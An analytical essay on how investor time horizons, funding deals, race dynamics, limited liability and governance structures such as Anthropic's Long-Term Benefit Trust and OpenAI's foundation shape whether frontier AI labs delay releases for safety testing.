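Suppose a lab that tests thoroughly has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and cutting its tests raises that to 2% or 4% (these numbers are invented).

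| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of none in 5 years | Chance of none in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 4% | 82% | 66% |

A lab that doubles its risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2% a year will still probably get through ten years without one. If an investor at first thinks the two levels of risk are equally likely, then after ten years without a catastrophe the investor should still put the chance that the lab is the riskier kind at 47%. Meanwhile, the riskier lab may have released its models sooner and reported higher earnings, so taking the risk would tend to raise its share price.

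Researchers would have the same difficulty. Rose had data on 35 airlines over as many as 30 years, but each had a fatal accident only about once every six years, too rarely for precise estimates. There are far fewer frontier AI labs than airlines, and they have existed for much less time.

Rose's solution was to count fatal and non-fatal accidents together, on the assumption that both have similar causes and that luck often decides whether anyone dies. Researchers could likewise use counts of small AI failures as a guide to the risk of large ones. This would work if the same precautions prevented both, but they may not. The most common workplace injuries are sprains and strains, and a refinery could prevent nearly all of them without replacing a faulty pressure valve. Similarly, a lab could make its models more reliable for ordinary users without learning whether those models could help someone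 attack a power grid.

Counts of minor failures also depend on who reports them. Among the large airlines Rose studied, higher profits were associated with more reports of dangerous incidents, such as near misses. Higher profits seem unlikely to have made those airlines more dangerous. Rose warns that airlines that care more about safety may report a higher share of their incidents, and the same could be true of AI labs.

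AI labs are also regulated differently from the companies in these studies. Caskey and Ozel found less harm where injuries were expensive for companies, and Thomas and colleagues found no extra emissions of the chemicals that the EPA monitors in real time. No regulator continuously monitors how thoroughly a lab tests its models. Earnings pressure could therefore reduce testing by more than the 12% or 15% changes in these studies might suggest, but the studies can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on labs.

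Shareholders have a reason to want a lab to take more care, because a disaster could destroy most of its value, whereas an injured worker costs a large company little. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading. But its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if a disaster did $5 trillion of damage, they would bear at most about a quarter of the cost.

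Shareholders could lose much less than that if nobody could prove that the lab was responsible. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, give the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively. The resulting addiction and overdoses can cost society far more than the companies ever pay in legal liabilities. Researchers could count opioid deaths, but an AI catastrophe would be rare, so they would learn more by measuring labs' precautions, such as how many weeks testers had with each model and whether managers released it before the testers had finished.

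## Are private owners more patient, and does patience mean caution?

A private lab doesn't publish quarterly results, and its share price doesn't change by the second, so its owners can in principle wait longer for profits. Whether they do depends on who they are and the terms of their investment. Venture funds have to return their investors' money by a set date. Technology companies and state funds can hold shares for decades, but they often want something else from the lab, such as orders for computing power. An owner who is willing to wait for profits may still want the lab to develop quickly if coming second would mean missing most of the market.

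### Funds with an end date

A venture fund is usually a partnership that lasts about ten years. Outside investors such as pension funds commit money at the start. The fund's managers invest it in companies, then sell the stakes and return the proceeds before the partnership ends. The deadline protects the outside investors, who might otherwise struggle to get their money out.

A fund's deadline matters when buyers know less about a company than the fund does and will pay full price only once they see results. A fund with three years left then has a reason to avoid a company that needs eight. In a perfect market the deadline wouldn't matter, because the fund could sell the company early for what it was worth.

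*Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) examines the investments of 3,435 funds between 1980 and 2010. Compared with funds in their first three years, older funds, which had less time left, chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older and had been through half a funding round more. Companies backed by funds with more time left also increased their number of patents faster. That could mean these funds picked more inventive companies, or just younger ones that were still building up their patents.

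Barrot ran the same test on investors without a deadline, namely companies' own venture arms and "evergreen" funds, which reinvest their proceeds instead of paying them out. The age of these funds did not affect which companies they chose, which suggests that the deadline explains the pattern. Among funds with a deadline, the effect was weaker when technology shares had done unusually well, probably because funds can then sell young companies quickly. A venture fund that owns part of an AI lab may therefore face little pressure from its deadline during a boom and much more after the market falls.

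A deadline can also encourage risk-taking. Barrot cites a 2008 study in which younger buyout funds made riskier deals towards the end of their lives, especially if their earlier deals had gone badly. *Venture Capital Influence on Innovation* found a similar pattern in biotechnology, where funds generally backed fewer exploratory projects as they aged, but funds with disappointing results kept backing them.

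Fund managers also want to raise their next fund, and a successful IPO helps them do it. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, studied 433 IPOs and found that young venture firms took companies public earlier than established firms did. The young firms' IPOs also sold shares further below their early trading price, which costs the existing owners money. Gompers argues that firms without a track record accept this cost to build a reputation. Hibara and Mathew (2004), in *Grandstanding and Venture Capital Firms in Newly Established IPO Markets*, found that young venture firms in Japan also took companies public earlier.

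Reputation may not be the only reason venture firms sell early. Pinheiro (2008), in *Venture Capital and Underpricing*, argues that a venture firm can look after only a few companies at once, so it sells some early to make room for new ones. Under either explanation, private owners push a company to list before it is ready.

None of these studies measured how fast companies released products or how long they tested them. The kind of investor they describe also now supplies only a small part of the big labs' money. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, together promised $110 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*. OpenAI raised a total of $122 billion early in the year, according to Kitson's (2026) *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The three companies,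 which have no fund to wind up, therefore account for about nine-tenths of that total.

### Owners who also sell to the lab

Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI would use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium AI chips and help develop models for Amazon's products. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) describes the deal as a trade of capital for computing demand.

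Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Amazon promised in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion on top of the $8 billion already invested, with $20 billion of the new money tied to milestones. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, about three times Amazon's total investment if Amazon invests the full amount.

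An investor that also sells computing power to a lab can wait decades to sell its shares, but it benefits whenever the lab uses more computing power. Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delayed launch reduces OpenAI's profit by $1 billion and its orders from Amazon by $1 billion, and that Amazon would have made 30% on those orders. Amazon loses $50 million as a shareholder and $300 million as a supplier. Fixed purchase commitments reduce the second loss, because the lab has to pay even if it uses less, but the supplier still gains if the lab grows fast enough to order more.

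State investment funds have no end date either, and they may want more than a financial return. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers of OpenAI's late-2026 funding round, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. A government that wants an AI industry at home may be willing to wait for dividends but want data centres built quickly.

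Many strategic investors are listed, so the stock market can put pressure on a private lab through its owners. In June 2026, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on news that OpenAI might delay its IPO until 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shareholders had bet on an early listing.

### Deadlines in OpenAI's deals

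Private investment contracts can contain deadlines of their own. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and the company's structure capped investors' profits. According to press reports, the new investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't change this structure within two years.

In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, but disclosed that the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

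These conditions made $20 billion depend on a decision about how to govern OpenAI, though they didn't require it to release models faster. The restructuring also changed what investors could gain from a very large success. Investors who have reached a cap on their returns get nothing more if the lab comes to dominate its market, while a bigger win is always worth more to investors without a cap.

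Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI depended partly on OpenAI's progress. Amazon paid $15 billion at first and promised another $35 billion. Under the terms in the filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Amazon had to pay the rest as soon as OpenAI met certain milestones or listed in the United States, but could pay sooner. EcomCrew gives a final deadline of 31 December 2028.

The public version of the filing leaves out the milestone. During the negotiations, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. But GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* treats this as speculation. If the report was right, OpenAI stood to receive $35 billion for reaching a level of capability, which would give it a strong reason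 to get there quickly when cash was short.

Amazon paid without waiting for an IPO. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, drawing on Amazon's quarterly report, says that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by the end of July. Meeting the milestone would have required Amazon to pay everything within five business days, so the partial payment of $13.7 billion was probably voluntary. The last payment may also have been voluntary, or OpenAI may have met the milestone. The case is therefore weak evidence that such conditions make a lab hurry, although the deal did offer money for going public.

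### How OpenAI's fundraising fell short

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors were offering to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. One person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the investment could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters.

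OpenAI later sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In late October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and then cut the amount to no more than $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. By early November it had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the smaller round was still incomplete on 1 December.

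The stock market helped determine what OpenAI's investors would pay, so they could hardly ignore it. The company also wanted to finish the funding round before Anthropic's IPO, since the two drew on similar investors. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reports that people close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. Investors in such a round are already thinking about what public shareholders will pay a few months later.

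In Stein's model, managers care most about their company's valuation when they need to raise money soon, and OpenAI needs a lot. Kitson reports a quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion. If the whole loss were cash, $20 billion would cover roughly four and a half months. OpenAI answered investors' doubts by citing a 70% rise in annualised revenue in the third quarter and 1.2 billion weekly users. Critics complained that its annualised figures were ambiguous. A private lab can thus face much the same demand for good short-term numbers as a listed one, without having to publish full accounts.

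Anthropic was in a stronger position even before it listed. It had $131 billion in hand, according to the reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its IPO and the accompanying share sale brought in more than $115 billion. For now, OpenAI probably has more reason to worry about its next few months' results than Anthropic does, even though OpenAI is the private company. Much of this difference comes from how fast OpenAI spends money, not from its private status. Staying private did let OpenAI postpone an IPO that its chief executive thought was badly timed, which is a kind of patience.

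### Staff sales and computing contracts

Staff share sales can add to the pressure on a private lab. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion in the SoftBank round that spring. A single sale price may determine how much an employee makes from their shares for a year or more, while staff at a listed company can spread out their sales.

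Computing contracts put pressure on a lab for longer than any share sale does. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic will spread the payments over many years and expects to grow, and it will have to grow to meet them.

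Such commitments work somewhat like debt, because the lab owes the money whether or not it has a new model to sell. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries became more common after companies' debts rose, and a lab with large fixed bills could have a similar reason to save on precautions. If the lab delayed a launch, it could use some of the computing power to train other models or run existing ones, but it would still have to pay the full bill without the new model's sales.

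A contract's headline total can overstate a lab's commitment. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, but InterCapital reports that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Other terms depend on when the lab goes public. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Amazon gave Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's IPO. That would be May 2029.

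Anthropic signed most of these contracts while it was private and still has to honour them as a listed company. If it speeds up in 2027, its computing bills may be as good an explanation as its new shareholders.

### When patience makes an owner race

If a lab found owners with no deadline, no computing power to sell and no need for cash, those owners would care more than a short-term investor about an accident that damaged the company years later. They would also care more about losing a lead that could last for decades.

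An example with invented numbers shows how concern about accidents can conflict with concern about losing the race. Six more weeks of testing would cost a lab $8 billion in lost sales. The testing would also prevent accidents costing the lab $20 billion on average, of which only $2 billion would come within a year. In a winner-takes-most race, the delay would also lower the lab's chance of winning a $5 trillion market by one percentage point, an expected loss of $50 billion.

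| Owner | Ordinary market | Winner-takes-most race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one year ahead | Cost $8 billion, benefit $2 billion: release | Cost $8 billion, benefit $2 billion: release |
| Looks decades ahead | Cost $8 billion, benefit $20 billion: test | Cost $58 billion, benefit $20 billion: release |

Patience leads to more testing in the ordinary market but not in the race. The patient owner switches to an early release once the delay lowers the chance of winning by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Whether patience leads to more testing therefore depends largely on whether a lead of a few weeks lasts.

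Anthropic's recent results suggest that a lab can survive falling behind for a while. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter of 2026 as a weak period for its models compared with rivals', yet its revenue grew 45% in three months. If customers keep switching to whichever model is best, a lab that loses six weeks can win them back.

A lead could last much longer if AI models did most of the research needed to build their successors, because the leading lab would then improve faster than the others. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes this process, called "closing the loop", the core of its business plan and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. By the same reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will take the other steps in "Pacing the Frontier", a proposal for slowing down, only if the rest of the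 industry does too. A patient owner in a race would want this strategy whether or not the company reported quarterly.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

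A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster, which matters to this choice only if the team wins, and that happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals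 the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

In a model of a race between n AI teams, each team chooses a safety level, s, equal to µ/(ne), where µ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning and e is how strongly teams object to a rival winning. If µ/(ne) is more than 1, teams take every precaution. When e and µ are both 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. No team wants this result, but a team that took more care on its own would be more likely to lose.

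The paper also works out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

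More enmity (e) makes the race more dangerous in every column. More teams usually do too, but they can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot (high µ) and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. Risk falls as skill becomes more important. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 0%, 33% or 42%, depending on what the teams know.

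Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions too, unless it is far ahead of the runner-up.

The model doesn't include investors, but their time horizon could affect e. Owners who plan to sell before any lab wins may not care much which one does. Owners who plan to hold their shares for decades lose far more if a rival takes the market, so for them e is closer to 1. An owner such as Amazon, which has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, loses less than an owner of just one of them.

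Rivals could learn more about a lab if it listed, since it would have to publish its sales and spending. They would probably learn only a little more, because private labs already publish benchmark scores and launch products that anyone can try. The result concerns information about capability, so it isn't an argument against publishing details of safety tests.

The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single race with a single winner, while real labs release many models, learn from their mistakes and share the market. It also has no regulators, and it assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some tests make a product better. The model is still useful for comparing owners because its teams take too few precautions even though they care only about the final result, so the danger doesn't come from short-termism.

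### Harm that the owners don't pay for

In the model, each team cares about a disaster only because it would lose its own prize. The teams would choose the same safety level even if the disaster also hurt a billion other people. Patient owners count the company's profits and losses over more years, but they still don't count this external harm.

Suppose six more weeks of testing would cost a lab $3 billion and reduce the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. The disaster would cost the company $200 billion and everyone else $2 trillion. The testing is well worth doing for society as a whole, because it prevents an expected loss of $11 billion, but only $1 billion of that loss would fall on the company, so the company is better off skipping it. That would be true even if its owners planned to hold their shares forever.

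The law can change this by making the lab pay for the damage it causes. If the lab had to pay for all of it, the testing would save the company $11 billion on average, and even a selfish owner would want it. But limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what their shares are worth, say $500 billion in total. To them the testing is worth half a percent of that, or $2.5 billion, which is less than it costs, so they skip it even though the law holds the company fully responsible.

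Limited liability can also make owners prefer a more dangerous strategy. Suppose a careful strategy would leave the lab worth $500 billion for certain. A faster one has a 90% chance of making it worth $700 billion and a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and does $2 trillion of damage to others. The faster strategy is worth $630 billion to shareholders on average, so they prefer it. Its average value falls to $430 billion once the damage to others is included.

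In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. The problem is worse for companies with little to lose. A lab close to running out of money might take a risk that the owners of a lab worth $1 trillion would refuse. An IPO that makes a lab richer could therefore give its shareholders more reason to be careful, though still not enough if the possible damage is several times what the lab is worth.

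Patience does help when the company will eventually pay for the harm. If victims can sue or regulators can shut down a product, the cost may come years after the release. Long-term owners have to take that cost into account, but owners who expect to sell first can ignore it unless buyers foresee it and pay less for the shares. Similarly, private equity funds improved safety in factories, where injuries cost the employer money, but patients died more often in the nursing homes they owned.

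State funds are a partial exception, because a government might care about harm to its own citizens even when its fund loses nothing. But the United Arab Emirates has only about 0.1% of the world's population, so if an AI disaster hurt people everywhere equally, an Emirati government that cared only about its own citizens would still ignore nearly all the harm.

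## Can founder control and public-benefit status protect a decision to delay?

Shareholders who want quick results can normally vote out directors who don't deliver them, unless someone else controls the vote. Anthropic has split control between its founders and a trust, a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), so the law requires their directors to consider the public as well as shareholders.

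Suppose a lab has a model ready to launch, and its testers ask for another 90 days. Whether they get the time depends on who has the authority to delay the launch, who can reverse that decision, and whether the company can afford to wait.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

The prospectus that Anthropic filed describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
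| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

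The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders hold 50.1% of this vote, so they win even if every other shareholder votes against them. The company can sell more Class A shares without reducing that percentage.

Their financial stake is much smaller. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the co-founders' shares make up about an eighth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that without special shares, a stake of that size would have given them only limited influence after the listing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this wouldn't weaken the Class F share.

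The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are siblings and would need only two other founders for a majority. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. This can't happen while all seven founders vote yes or no, but if one leaves or abstains, the remaining six could tie, and other shareholders could then decide the outcome.

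The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of them each year. The trust would still choose the majority of directors.

### What the trust can and can't do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. When Anthropic set it up, the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise in stages to three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now elects four of seven, though one of those seats needs additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

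The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei. Four of the five positions were filled in October 2026, by a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

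The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break most ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Until the trust filled the seat, its directors could have lost a vote on a delay even if all three voted together.

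Accounts differ on how much power the trust has over individual decisions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article from shortly before the filing, reported that the trust could block important company decisions. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to stop the action through its directors.

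On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. Critics had a different worry when the terms were still secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Amazon and Google might supply much of that majority. The two companies own about 28% of Anthropic between them, but their Class N shares have no ordinary vote.

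This makes it harder for big investors to remove the trust, but founders and staff may also want a fast launch. Many employees can sell shares after each earnings report, so a long delay could cost them money. The trust is a stronger check on the founders when the staff support it.

Outsiders have little power to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, shareholders can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. The relevant votes exclude the Class F share and any shares that trustees own. About 58% of Anthropic's stock is in voting shares, so 10% comes to roughly 780 million shares, which would cost about $69 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91.

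Several large funds could combine their holdings, but they would need a stake equal to more than two-thirds of all the shares sold in the IPO. Nobody who bought in the IPO could meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but a shareholder who suspected all of them of ignoring it would have no easy remedy.

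### Who decides whether to launch

At Anthropic, the testers' request for 90 more days would normally go to management. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A board committee helps oversee safety, but Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on a release.

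The board and the trust do have a direct say in one situation. Both must approve the risk report if management's case for releasing a risky model relies heavily on the argument that it adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. This safeguard is important because a lab in a race will often be tempted to argue that way.

In other cases, the trust would have to act through its directors, who could tell the chief executive to wait or replace them. Doing either could take longer than the few weeks before a launch, and the directors would first have to learn that the testers wanted more time.

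Anthropic's structure therefore protects a delay best when the chief executive wants it. Public shareholders can't vote to reverse the decision or replace most of the board. The structure helps testers much less if they want a delay and the chief executive wants to launch.

### What the law requires of a public benefit corporation

Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status gives its board "legal latitude". This is a fair description because the law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest.

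Courts also defer heavily to directors. If the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, their decision stands as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict. A board that gave up $3 billion of sales to finish safety tests would almost certainly meet this standard. Most boards that launched on time would too, because reasonable people could also approve that.

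The law lets only shareholders sue over the balance that directors strike, and they must hold at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's share price on 20 November, $2 million was about 22,500 shares. This is far easier to meet than the 10% threshold for enforcing the trust agreement, but the shareholders would still have to persuade a court that the decision was unreasonable.

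Directors owe no legal duty to the public under these rules. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with a lab's model could try to sue the company for damages, but couldn't sue its directors for giving safety too little weight. The shareholders who can sue the directors may have profited from the early launch.

Directors of an ordinary company can delay a product too. They can argue that an accident would hurt shareholders in the long run, and courts seldom second-guess such business decisions. PBC status matters more when a careful choice clearly costs shareholders money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above advisers' valuation of the company that its directors had to accept it, whatever they thought of him as an owner. A PBC's directors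 could have considered the public interest as well.

Companies also have wide freedom in how they measure the benefit they provide. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require an outside audit. There is also little experience with PBCs as large as Anthropic. Listed PBCs include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all far smaller.

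A company can also give up public-benefit status. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to press reports. Delaware's default rule lets holders of a majority of voting shares approve such a change. Anthropic would need substantial agreement from several groups to change its structure, Stokel-Walker reports, so its public purpose is harder to abandon than an ordinary PBC's.

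### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a more explicit power to delay a release. After the restructuring in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the commercial company and the right to appoint and remove all its directors. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI accepted that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a model's release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that OpenAI's directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

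OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than Anthropic's, who must balance safety against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also made its promises to public officials, who don't need to own shares to enforce them.

But this arrangement has two weaknesses. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone designated in his place, first decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces this problem.

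The foundation also gains when OpenAI becomes more valuable. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in October 2026, a 26% stake would be worth about $325 billion. The foundation could spend that money on good causes, so even directors who don't care about their own wealth might hesitate to order a delay that reduced the stake's value. Anthropic's trust owns no stake with a claim on profits, so it doesn't face this conflict.

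OpenAI's history shows that legal control may not be enough to enforce a decision. In November 2023, the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left. Fortune lists safety among the reasons for the dismissal, while an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. In either case, the board had the legal right to act but couldn't run the company without its staff, many of whom were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

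Similarly, when Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept the power to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states sold investments in Unilever in protest. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the territories. The independent board objected but couldn't stop the sale. People responsible for protecting a company's mission are most likely to face this kind of resistance when their decisions are expensive.

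SpaceX is not a public-benefit corporation, and Musk holds a majority of its votes through shares with extra voting rights. He could order xAI to delay a model for a year, and public shareholders could do little about it. But if he wanted to launch early, no trust or foundation could replace the directors who allowed it.

### Does insulation make managers more patient?

Founders whose extra votes protect them from losing their jobs still have other reasons in Stein's model to worry about the share price, such as wanting to sell shares or needing to raise money. At $88.91 a share, each Anthropic co-founder's Class A holding was worth about $21 billion, so each would lose about $2.1 billion if the price fell 10%. Even founders who plan to give most of that money to charity may want to have more to give.

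Investors seem willing to buy shares with weak votes. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while shares in those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

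This doesn't show that unequal votes caused the better returns. Investors are most willing to accept weak voting rights in companies they badly want to own, so founders with excellent businesses find it easiest to keep control. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder loses touch with the business.

In work first circulated in 2018, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed companies for longer, comparing those with unequal votes to similar ones with a single class of shares. Companies with unequal votes were worth more around the time of the IPO, but the advantage disappeared after roughly six to nine years. Controllers' financial stakes also tended to shrink over time relative to their votes. Founder control may therefore be most useful while a company is young and its founders understand it far better than investors do.

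In a 2017 article, the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued against letting such control last indefinitely. A brilliant founder may be a poor leader 20 years later, after the technology has changed, yet still be able to refuse to leave. They proposed that unequal voting rights expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed expiry date and lasts as long as enough founders remain, which could be decades.

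Bebchuk and Kastiel also worry about controllers who own only a small part of the company, because they bear little of the cost of a bad decision. If a founder who owns 2% wastes $1 billion of the company's money, the founder loses only $20 million. The same is true of a delay that costs the company $1 billion, so a founder can protect people outside the company mostly at other shareholders' expense, but one who cares more about winning the race can spend their money on that.

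Bernstein's finding about chief executives who also chair the board suggests that secure managers can resist some pressure. But all of this research concerns value or innovation, not how long companies tested their products.

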